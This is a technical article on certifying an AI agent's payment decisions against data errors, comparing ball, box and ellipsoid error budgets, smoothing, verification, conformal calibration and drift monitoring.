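The chance of error also accumulates over many decisions. To keep the total chance at 1%, the gate has to divide that 1% among all of them, which makes each test stricter. In one experiment, without this correction, smoothing certified 12% of the decisions that were safe throughout the budget. The share fell to 3.5% with a correction for 1,000 decisions and to 0.5% with a correction for a million. The Lipschitz gate certified 57% to 66%, depending on the domain. Its share doesn't fall as the number of decisions grows, because its test involves no sampling.

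#### Shaping the noise

To certify an ellipsoid, the gate adds noise with standard deviation σ·s_i to field i. After the same rescaling, the noise has the same standard deviation in every field and the budget is a ball, so the formula above applies. The bank doesn't have to retrain the network, although a network that wasn't trained with such noise may give poor answers.

Field-by-field noise also disturbs accurate fields less. If σ equals r, the four-field ball adds noise of 0.137 to every field, while the ellipsoid adds 0.169 to the noisy fields and 0.059 to the accurate ones. For a linear rule at this σ and τ = 0.90, smoothing requires 2.28 times the margin of the exact test for both shapes, so it doesn't change which shape certifies more decisions. For a network, the effect depends on how robust it is to noise in each field.

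Gaussian noise is a poor match for a box because the gate has to cover the corners. With four fields, the figures are therefore 4.98 for the box and 3.08 for the ellipsoid, the same as for a Euclidean Lipschitz bound. Other noise distributions certify a box directly, such as one with density proportional to e^(−m/λ), where m is the largest entry of the noise and λ sets its scale. But m then averages k·λ, so the network has to tolerate more noise as the number of fields grows.

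### Fitting the noise to the network

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of field-by-field noise on large image classifiers. The standard approach at the time added equal noise to every pixel and certified a ball. *ANCER* proved that Gaussian noise with a separate scale for each pixel certifies an ellipsoid, then chose those scales individually for each image.

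The method starts from the best uniform noise level for the image. It then adjusts the pixels' noise levels over 100 steps to maximize the volume of the certified ellipsoid, while aiming to keep the original ball inside it. Since volumes in thousands of dimensions are hard to compare, the researchers report a "proxy radius", the ellipsoid's radius r multiplied by the geometric mean of its noise scales. For a ball, this equals the ordinary radius.

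They tested ANCER on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on the larger ImageNet. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, a fixed noise level gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 51% of images. Choosing the noise level for each image, but keeping it the same in every direction, raised this to 62%, and ANCER raised it to 77%. These figures count only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid, not the extra volume in other directions. The average proxy radius of the ellipsoids was 38% to 63% larger than with uniform noise chosen for each image. With ANCER, certifying a CIFAR-10 image on this type of network took 2.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 for fixed noise, and an ImageNet image took 147 seconds, compared with 109.5.

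A larger certified volume isn't necessarily useful to a payment gate. ANCER's ellipsoid extends in directions where the network's answer stays the same, whereas an error budget has to match the errors in the data. Suppose the budget allows errors of up to 0.05 in risk or 300 euros in spending. A certified ellipse that extends to 0.04 and 1,000 euros has more than twice the area, but it doesn't contain the budget, so the payment fails. For diagonal ellipsoids, the certified half-axis has to be at least as long as the budget's in every field. At a given approval probability, making the noise proportional to the error scales avoids certifying far more than the budget requires in some fields at the expense of others.

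#### Noise that changes with the input

Another problem with ANCER is that each image gets its own noise, and so its own smoothed rule. A certificate shows that the rule chosen for one image gives the same answer for nearby images, but those images may get different rules. Eiras and colleagues therefore store certified regions and their answers. If a later image falls inside a stored region, the system reuses that region's answer. The memory and search time grow with use, and the results can depend on the order in which images arrive. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline work.

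*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends both ideas. It shows how to convert any smoothing certificate for equal noise into one for noise that varies by field. If the original certifies all errors of size at most R in some norm, the new one certifies all errors whose size is at most R after dividing each field's error by that field's noise scale. The certified region can be a box, a diamond or an ellipsoid, depending on the norm.

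Their theorem also allows noise that is correlated between fields, which gives a tilted ellipsoid. They avoid this for images because an ImageNet picture has 150,528 inputs, so the matrix would have over 22 billion entries. A payment record with six fields needs only 36 entries, so size isn't a problem there, though the bank still has to estimate the correlations.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the noise: a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, one learned pattern for the whole dataset, and a learned pattern for each image. They report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. This best-case figure comes from images, so it is a poor guide to records with a handful of fields. They use volume only as an auxiliary measure, not as a formal guarantee.

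For noise that depends on the image, Hong, Kundu and colleagues compute the pattern from the clean image and hold it fixed throughout the certified region. In use, a classifier may receive only the altered image, from which it can't recover the clean image's noise pattern. An authorization gate doesn't have this problem because it never has to classify the true record. It chooses the noise pattern from the observed record, and the certificate shows that the rule with this pattern would also approve the true record. However, each noise pattern defines a separate rule, and all of these rules have to match the policy.

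Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve the problem without stored answers. They prove that the noise level may vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the certified region. Their system uses two smoothed networks. The first picks a noise level and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image with that noise and certifies its own radius. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, with the two chances of error added together.

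This method beat earlier input-dependent methods on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% to 20.0% at radii from 0.5 to 1.0. It took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The noise is still equal in every pixel, so the certified region is a ball.

A bank that uses the same error scales for every payment needs none of this, because its noise never changes. The problem arises if, for example, the bank gives older data a wider budget. If the gate sets the noise by age band and the recorded age is reliable, the noise stays constant throughout each budget, as Sun and colleagues require. If the recorded age may be wrong, the gate can treat it as another uncertain category.

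### Complete verification

Lipschitz bounds and smoothing can refuse a record even when the network would approve every plausible version of it. Complete verification avoids this by searching the entire error budget for a record that the network would reject. It works for networks built from units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. The solver represents each unit's state with an on/off variable. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear, so the search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

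A box fits this program directly because its limits are linear. Each field has a lower and an upper limit, so six fields add 12 inequalities. A ball or an ellipsoid adds a quadratic constraint, which requires a different and usually slower solver. The alternative is to enclose the ball or ellipsoid in a polytope, a shape with flat faces. More faces give a closer fit but add more inequalities. Delattre and colleagues enclosed their ball in a polytope, so their search was complete for the polytope but could refuse a record that was safe throughout the ball.

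The simplest polytope is a box, and some verification tools work directly with boxes. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for proving properties of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, represents its region as a box, or encloses a set of another shape in an axis-aligned box. It then checks ranges for the network's outputs over the whole box. If the bottom of the range for "approve" is above the top of the range for "refuse", the decision is certified. This is faster than a complete search, but it can fail to certify safe records because the computed ranges may be too wide.

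Such a tool reverses the result of the Lipschitz example. A box drawn around the four-field ball or ellipsoid must extend to that shape's largest error in every field. The calibrated box fits inside both enclosing boxes, so an exact search over it certifies every decision that a search over either of them would. A bank planning to use this kind of tool should calibrate a box from the start.

Delattre and colleagues used complete verification to learn why their Lipschitz gate certified so few decisions. By their measure, the gate reached between 0.32 and 0.37 in the three test domains, while complete verification of the trained network reached 1.00. In the remaining cases, the network approved everywhere within the budget, but its score at the observed record was too low for the Lipschitz test to prove it. In such a case, training the network to learn larger margins could add far more certified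 decisions than changing the budget's shape.

### Computing costs

Delattre and colleagues measured the time per decision for each method, always with a ball.

| Method | What it certifies | Shapes it handles directly | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear test | the written policy | all three | under 1 µs |
| Lipschitz bound | the network | ball, or ellipsoid on rescaled fields | 7–17 ms |
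| Gaussian smoothing | the smoothed network | ball, or ellipsoid with field-by-field noise | 10–132 ms |
| Complete verification | the network | box | about 1.7 s |

The exact test takes longer on larger policies. An uncompiled Python version took a median of 38.8 microseconds on policies with up to 12 conditions and eight fields. The smoothing time depends mainly on the number of samples. With nine category combinations, smoothing took about 10 milliseconds at 2,000 samples per combination and about 46 milliseconds at 10,000.

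Switching from a ball to an ellipsoid barely changes the Lipschitz and smoothing times, because the gate runs the network the same number of times. Only complete verification becomes a different problem when the shape changes, and the published times don't show how different. At 1.7 seconds, complete verification would add about two thirds to the 2.5 seconds the language model needs for its output. Delattre and colleagues use it for offline audits.

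### A certified network can still be wrong

All three methods show only that the network would give the same answer throughout the budget, not that the answer is right. If the network has learned to approve a kind of payment that the policy forbids, it may do so for every plausible error, and the certificate would then be useless even though it is valid.

Delattre and colleagues measured this gap by training networks on policies they already knew. In one test, the Lipschitz gate certified about 65% of the decisions that the exact test would have certified, and none of them broke the policy, though given the sample size the true violation rate could be as high as 2.2%. In another test, on card transactions, 8.2% of the decisions the gate certified were unsafe under the written policy somewhere in the budget. Complete verification doesn't remove such mistakes, because it certifies the network's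 errors too. In one domain, 0.85% of the decisions it certified violated the policy.

The gap can widen when the record has more fields. None of a smoothed gate's certified decisions were unsafe with up to 50 numerical fields, but 23% were unsafe with 100. In a related experiment, the policy depended on only five of the 100 fields. A network given all 100 agreed with the policy in 74% of cases, while one given only those five agreed in 98%. Leaving out fields the policy doesn't use therefore helps the network as well as the error budget.

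The hardest case has no written policy to compare with. Delattre and colleagues trained gates on the fraud labels of the card transactions. The network could predict these labels only moderately well, ranking a fraudulent payment as riskier than a legitimate one in about 72% of pairs. The Lipschitz gate certified 72% of the legitimate transactions, but an attacker who could alter records within the budget still got 41% of the fraudulent ones approved, compared with 47% to 49% for an uncertified gate. The smoothed gate let through only 4.4%, but it certified only 40% of the legitimate transactions.

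The coverage guarantee therefore needs a second term when the rule is learned. If the error is inside the budget and the decision is certified, the network would also approve the true record. The action can then be unsafe only if the network is wrong about that true record. Hence

P(certified and unsafe) ≤ P(error outside the budget) + P(network wrongly approves the true record).

With 95% coverage and a network that wrongly approves 2% of true records, up to 7% of all decisions could be both certified and unsafe. Smoothing adds a small chance of sampling error. The bank can estimate the wrong-approval rate by running the network on past records whose true values and outcomes are now known. If it uses smoothing, it has to test the smoothed rule with the same noise and threshold.

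This estimate assumes that future payments resemble past ones and that nobody chooses the errors. An attacker can look for records that the network misjudges, so for the 8.2% above, a decision is unsafe if any record in the budget breaks the policy. No choice of shape reduces the second term, but the exact test removes it if the policy can be written as linear conditions.

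## How a calibrated budget fails in use

With 95% coverage, up to 5% of errors may fall outside the budget, but such an error does harm only if it pushes the score past the threshold. Under the rule from the worked comparison that weights all four fields equally, a decision whose margin exactly equals the penalty has about a 0.04% chance of being overturned by a random error with the ball, 0.0004% with the box and 0.1% with the ellipsoid. These chances are small because the three penalties are 3.3, 4.5 and 3.1 times the score error's standard deviation of 0.041.

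Most certified decisions have more margin than this. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the ellipsoid produces about one false allow in 23,000 certified decisions. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a planning example in which risk also differs at equal coverage: three sets each cover 85% of outcomes but have different worst-case losses.

However, an operator who knows only the coverage can't assume that the risk is this low. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the highest expected loss that is compatible with a given coverage. It is the worst loss inside the set plus, if losses can be larger outside, α times the difference. Suppose a wrong approval costs the bank the full amount of the payment, and a review costs 4 euros. A certified payment causes no loss inside the budget, so at α =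 0.05 the highest expected loss is 5% of the amount. Approval is then sure to be cheaper than review only for payments of up to 80 euros. If the bank knew that just 0.1% of such approvals were wrong, the limit would be 4,000 euros. (The derivation assumes 95% coverage for every kind of record, which is more than the usual calibration provides.)

### Why the six-field experiment had so many false allows

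Delattre and colleagues compared the three shapes and found a false-allow rate of about 3.8%, far above the rates for normal errors. They attribute the false allows to errors outside the budget.

If the 3.8% is a share of certified decisions, and the errors don't depend on the record, about three quarters of the uncovered errors overturned a decision. Heavy tails alone probably don't explain such a high proportion. When a cache returned entries for the wrong key, nearly every error was outside a ball of radius 0.10, but only 24% to 33% of certified decisions became false allows. When the software put values in the wrong fields, about 86% of errors were outside the ball, and 3% to 9% of certified decisions became false allows. These tests used different policies, so the comparison is rough.

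The proportion would be easier to explain if the researchers had aimed the errors at the threshold. In another test, they kept the budget at 0.10 and applied the most harmful error of a given size. Errors of size 0.11 overturned 4.6% of certified decisions in one domain and 8.3% in the other. Errors of size 0.50 overturned at least 98% in both.

A different denominator is a less likely explanation. If the 3.8% were a share of all decisions, it would be more than independent errors can cause. With independent errors, at most 5% of certified decisions could go wrong. Even if the published certified shares refer to all decisions, that is at most 2.3% of all decisions for the ball and 3.1% for the ellipsoid.

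The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle the matter, so an operator can't use the 3.8% to predict the rate for another policy.

### Setting the radius from false allows

A bank can measure its own rate by running the gate on past records whose true values it now knows. Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, estimate the risk of an existing budget in this way, with a small correction for the unseen next case. For false allows, their simpler formula is

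(number of false allows + 1) / (n + 1).

With two false allows among the bank's 400 check records, the estimate is 3/401, or about 0.75% of all decisions. If past and future cases are exchangeable, the estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true rate. A single estimate may still be too low, since two false allows in 400 records are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

An estimated false-allow rate far below what the bank is willing to accept suggests that the budget is too large. The bank can then calibrate the radius directly to the false-allow rate, using conformal risk control. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives four conditions for this method. The loss must be bounded, a more cautious setting must never increase it, the most cautious setting must meet the target, and the data must be exchangeable. A gate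 can satisfy the first three because a false allow counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and a larger radius can only remove certifications.

The bank tries radii on the 199 radius records and chooses the smallest one for which the formula above gives at most the target rate. For a target of 1%, that radius may produce one false allow, since 2/200 = 1%. Bao and colleagues prove for a related method that calibrating safety directly never requires a larger radius than calibrating coverage at the same permitted error rate.

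*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate mobile apps. An agent executes an action only if the action's estimated risk is below a calibrated threshold. According to the paper, a 1% target means that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula divides harmful executed actions by all proposed actions, so more than 1% of executed actions can be harmful.

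A guarantee on the share of certified decisions that are wrong is harder to obtain, because a larger radius can increase that share. Suppose a gate certifies 100 payments, two of them wrongly. If a larger radius removes 50 correct approvals and neither wrong one, the share rises from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves guarantees for losses of this type. They require the calibrated setting to be stable, meaning close to the one a suitable reference method would choose if the new case were included in its data.

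A disadvantage of direct control is that the bank has to recalibrate when it changes a rule, because the radius depends on the rules and margins in the past records. A budget with 95% coverage remains valid for any rule as long as the errors stay the same. A bank that often changes its rules may therefore prefer to calibrate for coverage and use the false-allow count as a check.

### Stale data

Both kinds of calibration assume that future errors resemble past ones, and this can stop being true within seconds. Delattre and colleagues measured how far each payment card's normalized values moved over time in the IEEE-CIS transactions. The 95th-percentile error passed their radius of 0.10 when the data were about 10 seconds old, then kept growing.

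| Age of the data | 95th-percentile error | False allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

More than half of the drift over 120 days occurred in the first minute. The exact figures are uncertain because a finer series of measurements gave false-allow rates of 3% to 5% for data between 30 and 90 seconds old, compared with 1.8% at 60 seconds in the table.

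The gate's certificates did not reveal the problem, because every certified decision was still safe throughout the declared budget. The warning sign is the age of the data, which the gate can check by comparing each record's timestamp with a limit and refusing older records before it tests anything. But in this experiment, none of the limits under a minute that had enough data to evaluate kept false allows below 1%. The researchers therefore recommend recomputing the scores at the moment of the decision.

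The alternative is a larger budget, which certifies fewer decisions. If we again spread the margins evenly from 0 to 0.4 and scale the weights to length 1, a ball of radius 0.10 certifies 75% of the decisions that satisfy the rule on the observed record. A ball of radius 0.174 certifies 56.5%, and one of radius 0.306 certifies 23.5%.

A box or an ellipsoid can limit this drawback if only some fields change quickly. A customer's spending total may change within a minute, while the age of the account hardly does. As the record gets older, the bank can increase the error scale only for spending, whereas a ball has to grow in every field.

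### Other changes in the errors

A budget can also fail because the bank switches data suppliers, serves different customers or deploys a different agent. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that predict chronic kidney disease. Their prediction sets were meant to cover 90% of outcomes but covered only 22% to 25% in a new patient population.

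Coverage can change even if the source of the data stays the same. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) tested sets that predict where a controlled system will move. When the starting positions and the controller both changed, two existing methods with a 95% target covered only 66.7% and 11.3% of the movements. A payment gate could have a similar problem if a new agent requests kinds of records that were rare in the calibration data.

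A change in conditions after calibration can also make a budget too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that controls the costs and carbon emissions of AI agents. When a limit calibrated on short conversations was applied to long ones, coverage rose to 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the system rejected work unnecessarily.

#### Detecting a change

Such a change shows up directly in the share of audited records whose errors fall outside the budget. The audit has to include refused payments as well as approved ones, because errors may differ between the two groups. The bank also has to account for how often it tests. If it tests weekly with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is about 93%, even if nothing changes.

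*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids this problem by treating monitoring as a series of fair bets. For example, the bank starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It doubles the stake whenever an audited error is outside the budget and multiplies it by 0.947 otherwise. If 5% of errors are outside, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The bank can therefore check the stake after every record and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If the share outside rises to 10%, the alarm comes after about 145 audited records, and at 25% it comes after about 23.

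This simple bet could trigger the alarm when nothing has changed, because an unlucky calibration sample may produce a budget that leaves out 8% of errors from the start. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for the chance variation in the calibration sample and keeps that sample fixed. Some monitors instead add each new observation to the comparison sample, so after a change the new errors gradually start to look normal.

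Monitors that average over a long period can be slow to detect a sudden change. Delattre and colleagues tested one that bounds the false-allow rate over the whole life of a gate. When they suddenly raised the rate from 2% to 12%, the monitor took 9,881 more audits to stop the gate. They recommend adding a second monitor that compares two recent periods.

Changes that affect only part of the data are harder to detect. In tests reported in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the monitor took much longer to detect them than changes throughout the data. A bank should therefore also count uncovered errors by data source and how often each field exceeds its usual range.

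Some changes in the errors are harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors a model's loss instead and looks only for changes that make its performance unacceptably worse. For a gate, this means tracking false allows, the outcome the bank cares about. But if false allows are rare, detecting an increase takes many audits. Uncovered errors are more frequent and can give an earlier warning.

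#### Recalibrating

After an alarm, the bank can send all payments to reviewers while it collects new errors and recalibrates. If all the errors have grown by the same factor, a new radius is enough. If the errors have changed in only some fields, the bank should also estimate new error scales, because outdated scales make the penalty larger than necessary.

A gate can also adjust its radius continuously. Adaptive conformal inference, the method that restored 90.0% coverage in *Green SARC*, changes the permitted share of misses after every case. With the 0.02 adjustment rate used there and a 95% target, an uncovered error lowers the permitted share by 1.9 percentage points, and a covered one raises it by 0.1. These changes cancel out when one error in 20 is uncovered.

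Starting from 5%, three uncovered errors in a row would push the permitted share below zero. The radius would then be infinite, and the gate would refer almost every payment until enough covered errors came in. A lower adjustment rate avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly to a real change. The method also requires the true values soon after each decision. It controls only average coverage over the long run, so coverage may be poor right after a change.

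### One coverage figure for several kinds of error

A single coverage figure can hide a kind of error that the budget hardly covers. Delattre and colleagues injected several faults and measured how often the resulting numerical error stayed inside a ball of radius 0.10.

| Fault | Errors inside the ball |
|---|---|
| Small random differences between readings | 99.8% |
| Inconsistent normalization | 97.4% |
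| Outdated cache entry | about 64% |
| Values in the wrong fields | 13–18% |
| Cache entry for the wrong key | 0–1% |

Overall coverage depends on how common each fault is. If all five faults are equally common, the ball covers about 55% of errors. If 95% of errors are small random differences and 5% come from values in the wrong fields, it covers about 95.6%. In the second case, about 96% of the misses come from values in the wrong fields, even though the overall figure looks like a successful calibration. Coverage measured on injected faults therefore predicts coverage in use only if the mix of faults is realistic.

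The researchers found the same problem when they sent faults through real software to Marble, a decision engine for detecting fraud and money laundering. They calibrated a radius of 0.052 for the faults the budget was meant to cover. Across all these faults, only 0.6% of the test cases had an error that fell outside the budget and changed the engine's decision. The figure was 2.0% for outdated cache entries alone and 31% for entries with the wrong key.

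The bank can find such gaps by recording the cause of each audited error and calculating coverage for each cause. If entries are outdated, the bank needs fresher data or a wider budget. If faults produce moderate errors, the bank can calibrate a radius for each fault and use the largest, but 95% coverage then requires at least 19 records per fault.

None of the three shapes is a practical remedy for values in the wrong fields. Suppose a payment has a true risk of 0.15 and true spending of 4,000 euros, which is 0.40 when divided by the range of 10,000. Its score is 15 + 80 = 95, so the bank should refuse it. If the software swaps the two normalized values, the record shows a risk of 0.40 and spending of 1,500 euros, and the score is 70.

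The swap produces an error of −0.25 in risk and +0.25 in normalized spending. Any ball, box or diagonal ellipsoid that contains this error also contains the error of +0.25 in both fields, because these shapes are symmetric in each field. That second error raises the score by 25 + 50 = 75 points, so a budget that covers the swap would certify only payments with a score of 5 or less. The software has to prevent the fault instead, by checking that each value has the right field name and that the record belongs to the right customer.

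### Errors that somebody chooses

Coverage measured on accidental errors doesn't constrain someone who can choose the errors, so the system has to enforce the limits on the fields. For example, it can require signed data, or compare each value with a second trusted source and refuse the record if the two differ too much.

The shape of the budget has to match these checks. Separate limits on each field enforce a box, because a person who controls the record can push every field to its limit at once. In the original payment example, that person could raise the score by the box's full 11 points. The ellipsoid's penalty is only 7.8 points, so a bank using it would certify some payments that they could make unsafe. A bank that uses the ellipsoid also has to enforce a limit on the combined error.

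A sudden increase in refusals can be a sign of manipulation. When Delattre and colleagues deliberately selected records close to the threshold, their exact gate's refusal rate rose from about 41% to as much as 99%. None of the records it still approved were unsafe within the budget, but a bank in this situation would have far more payments to review. Limiting the number of requests from each source kept the refusal rate at 37%, but it meant dropping 84% of the hostile requests unprocessed.

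## When a more detailed shape is worth its cost

A bank may know how errors in different fields are correlated and which rules the gate will apply, but the diagonal ellipsoid ignores both. A full ellipsoid accounts for the correlations, and a decision-fitted budget accounts for the rules. Either can reduce penalties considerably, but the full ellipsoid needs more data, and the fitted budget needs recalibrating when the rules change.

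### Errors that occur together

A full ellipsoid describes the errors with a covariance matrix Σ instead of a list of scales. The diagonal of the matrix holds the squared scales s_i², and the entry for fields i and j is ρ·s_i·s_j, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The budget contains every error with eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ r². A change of variables turns it into a ball, as with the diagonal ellipsoid, and the penalty is

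r·√(wᵀΣw).

For two fields, the expression under the root is

s₁²w₁² + s₂²w₂² + 2ρ·s₁s₂·w₁w₂.

The diagonal ellipsoid leaves out the last term. If two errors tend to rise together, this term increases the penalty for a rule that adds the two fields and reduces it for a rule that subtracts one from the other.

Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The normalized sum, (e₁ + e₂)/√2, then has a standard deviation of √1.8, or about 1.34. The normalized difference, (e₁ − e₂)/√2, has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. If we ignore the correlation, we get 1 for both. The penalties for normal errors at 95% coverage are as follows.

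| The rule limits | Standard deviation of the score error | Penalty: diagonal ellipsoid | Penalty: full ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| the normalized sum | 1.34 | 2.67 | 3.28 |
| one field | 1 | 2.67 | 2.45 |
| the normalized difference | 0.45 | 2.67 | 1.09 |

The diagonal ellipsoid still covers 95% of errors, because calibration raises its radius from 2.45 to 2.67. But it protects too little against errors in the sum and too much against errors in the difference. Its penalty is 2.0 standard deviations for the sum and 6.0 for the difference, while the full ellipsoid's is 2.45 for both. A decision that barely passes the rule on the sum has a 2.3% chance of being wrong under the diagonal ellipsoid and 0.7% under the full one. For the difference, the diagonal ellipsoid guards against errors that almost never happen.

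A full ellipsoid can certify more decisions than a diagonal one when the rules compare fields. If a bank's rules mostly add up money fields that share an exchange rate, the full ellipsoid certifies fewer decisions but gives better protection.

Suppose a company automatically pays an invoice if it exceeds the purchase order by at most 50 euros. Both amounts have an error scale of 20 euros, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same exchange rate converts both. The full ellipsoid's penalty is 31 euros, so the company can automatically pay invoices up to 19 euros above the order. The diagonal ellipsoid's penalty is over 75 euros, so even an invoice that matches the order exactly goes to a reviewer.

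A full ellipsoid requires more data because its matrix has 21 entries to estimate for six fields and 210 for 20 fields, while a diagonal ellipsoid needs only one scale per field. With normal errors, n records and k fields, the estimated standard deviation can be wrong by a fraction of about √(k/n) in the worst-estimated direction. For six fields, that is 17% with 201 records and 45% with 30. Calibrating the radius on separate records preserves the coverage, but the penalties will be too large in some directions and too small in others.

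A compromise is to estimate only the correlations that have a known cause. If the invoice and order amounts are the only fields that share an exchange rate, a six-field record needs six scales and one correlation, for a total of seven numbers.

### Fitting the budget to the rules

All the ellipsoids protect against errors in every direction, including those that don't affect any of the bank's rules. A decision-fitted budget measures an error only by its effect on the known thresholds.

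With a single threshold, this means setting the required margin directly. For normal errors, it is 1.645 standard deviations of w·e. In the four-field example with equal weights, that is 0.068, compared with 0.127 for the diagonal ellipsoid. If the decisions' margins are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the certified share rises from 68.3% to 83.1%.

With several thresholds, the budget contains every error that satisfies

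w_j·e ≤ r·c_j for every threshold j,

where c_j is a typical size for the score error at that threshold, such as its standard deviation in the scale records. The set is a polyhedron, with one flat face per threshold. To calibrate it, the bank gives each radius record the largest value of w_j·e/c_j over all thresholds, sorts these scores and picks the usual rank. The penalty for threshold j is then r·c_j.

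If c_j is the ellipsoid's penalty at r = 1, the fitted budget can't have a larger penalty than the ellipsoid for any threshold on the list. An error of size q in the ellipsoid's norm raises the score at threshold j by at most q·c_j, so the error's fitted score is at most q. Since this is true of every calibration record, the 190th smallest fitted score can't exceed the 190th smallest ellipsoid score. The same argument works for the ball and the box.

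With five rules, as in the worked comparison, letting each threshold fail in 1% of cases means that all five hold together in at least 95%. Each threshold then needs a penalty of 2.33 standard deviations, which is less than any of the three standard shapes requires for any rule. The average certified share is 78.0%, compared with 70.9% for the diagonal ellipsoid.

Part of this gain comes from giving up protection that the ellipsoid provides beyond its stated coverage. In the example with one threshold, a decision that barely passes has a 5% chance of being wrong under the fitted budget and 0.1% under the ellipsoid. Over all certified decisions, the false-allow rate is about one in 390 under the fitted budget and one in 23,000 under the ellipsoid. Both budgets meet the 5% limit, but an operator who wants fewer false allows can get them by calibrating the fitted budget to a higher coverage.

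The main disadvantage is that the bank has to recalibrate whenever it changes a weight or adds a rule that weights the fields differently. If it has kept the error vectors of its past records, it can recalibrate without collecting new data, but somebody still has to check and approve the new radius. Changing only the limit, such as from 80 to 75 points, requires no recalibration because it doesn't affect w·e.

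Forgetting to recalibrate for a new rule is dangerous because the old budget may allow unlimited errors in a direction that affects only that rule. A system that correctly calculated the worst case would then refuse every decision under the new rule, but one that reused an old penalty could approve unsafe decisions.

### Evidence from advertising, buildings and groceries

Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Conformal Uncertainty for Pacing Decisions in Streaming Advertising*, study a platform that must decide how fast each campaign spends its budget before it knows how large the audience will be. They score a forecast error by its largest effect, in either direction, on any spending policy the platform might use. They prove that any measure of a standard type that protects all these policies must be at least as large as theirs for every error. A rule with only an upper limit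 can do slightly better, because errors that lower the score are harmless.

*Ball, Box or Ellipsoid* tests the theorem on eight generated policy directions in a 16-dimensional space, using 500 random errors and some errors aimed at those directions. Replacing the exact set of directions with an enclosing ball made the certificates 2.36 times as large on average, and an enclosing box made them 3.72 times as large. Leaving out one direction made the certificate too small for 15.1% of the errors tested. An operator who adds a rule without recalibrating takes this risk.

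The ratios of 2.36 and 3.72 show how much a certificate can grow when it also protects policies that nobody will use. They don't measure the penalties for the ball and box budgets in the earlier sections, because the enclosing sets contain the policies' weights, not the errors. A box around the weights corresponds to a diamond-shaped set of errors. The test also didn't match the sets' coverage.

Shekhar and Howard also simulated campaigns based on two public datasets, with 12 policies to choose from. On the Criteo advertising data, a radius calibrated on the length of the whole forecast error certified no policy, while the fitted method certified one. That policy broke a limit in one of 30 test periods, compared with five for a policy chosen from the forecast without an error budget. On the KuaiRand video data, neither method certified a policy, because the margins were too small even for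 the fitted budget.

The guarantee for the certified policy is slightly weaker than the paper claims. It depends on four limits, each of which should hold in 97.5% of cases. A conformal limit at that level needs at least 39 calibration records, but the simulation had only 30. If the researchers used the largest of the 30 errors for each limit, all four limits hold with a probability of at least 87%, rather than the intended 90%.

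When a gate has written rules, their weights directly give the faces of its polyhedron. A planner who hasn't yet chosen a decision can't get the faces this way, so *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* learns them from data. It uses one set of records to search for the polyhedron with the lowest worst-case cost, and another to set the radius. The paper tests this method on a dataset of building designs, where the planner divides a budget between heating and cooling. All the sets had about 90% coverage, and the results are averages over 80 random splits of the data.

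| Set | Worst-case cost | Regret | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with the same limit for both loads | 0.386 | 0.038 | under 0.01 s |
| Ball | 0.339 | 0.076 | under 0.01 s |
| Box with separate limits | 0.279 | 0.047 | under 0.01 s |
| Learned polyhedron | 0.236 | 0.056 | 860 s |

The learned polyhedron had the lowest worst-case cost, 39% below that of the box with one limit but only 15% below that of the box with separate limits. Giving each quantity its own limit therefore achieved most of the improvement over the box with one limit, and it takes almost no computing time. Both boxes also had lower regret than the polyhedron, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight.

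The gain also depends on the task. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the learned polyhedron's worst-case cost was only 1.5% below the ball's. The long computing time is less of a problem, because most of it is spent searching for an exact solution. In a separate test, an approximate method took about two seconds and gave worst-case costs 1% to 9% higher.

Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, report larger savings from ConfRO, a method that places a calibrated set around a forecast. They used it to plan a week of deliveries for 500 store-product pairs at a Chinese online grocer. Compared with an ellipsoid, the best version of ConfRO reduced costs by 18.1% at 50% coverage and 27.0% at 90%.

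However, that ellipsoid used no information about the particular store, product or week, so the comparison mixes the effect of the set's shape with that of the forecast's quality. The paper's cost table allows a rough separation of the two. At 90% coverage, the ellipsoid's plans cost 68.9, plans based on the forecast without any budget cost 54.5, and ConfRO's plans cost about 50.3. The forecast alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the saving at 90% coverage, and a little over half at 50%.

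The remaining difference also depends on how the researchers tested the plans. They multiplied recorded demand by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.4, which raised it by 10% on average and so favoured plans with extra stock.

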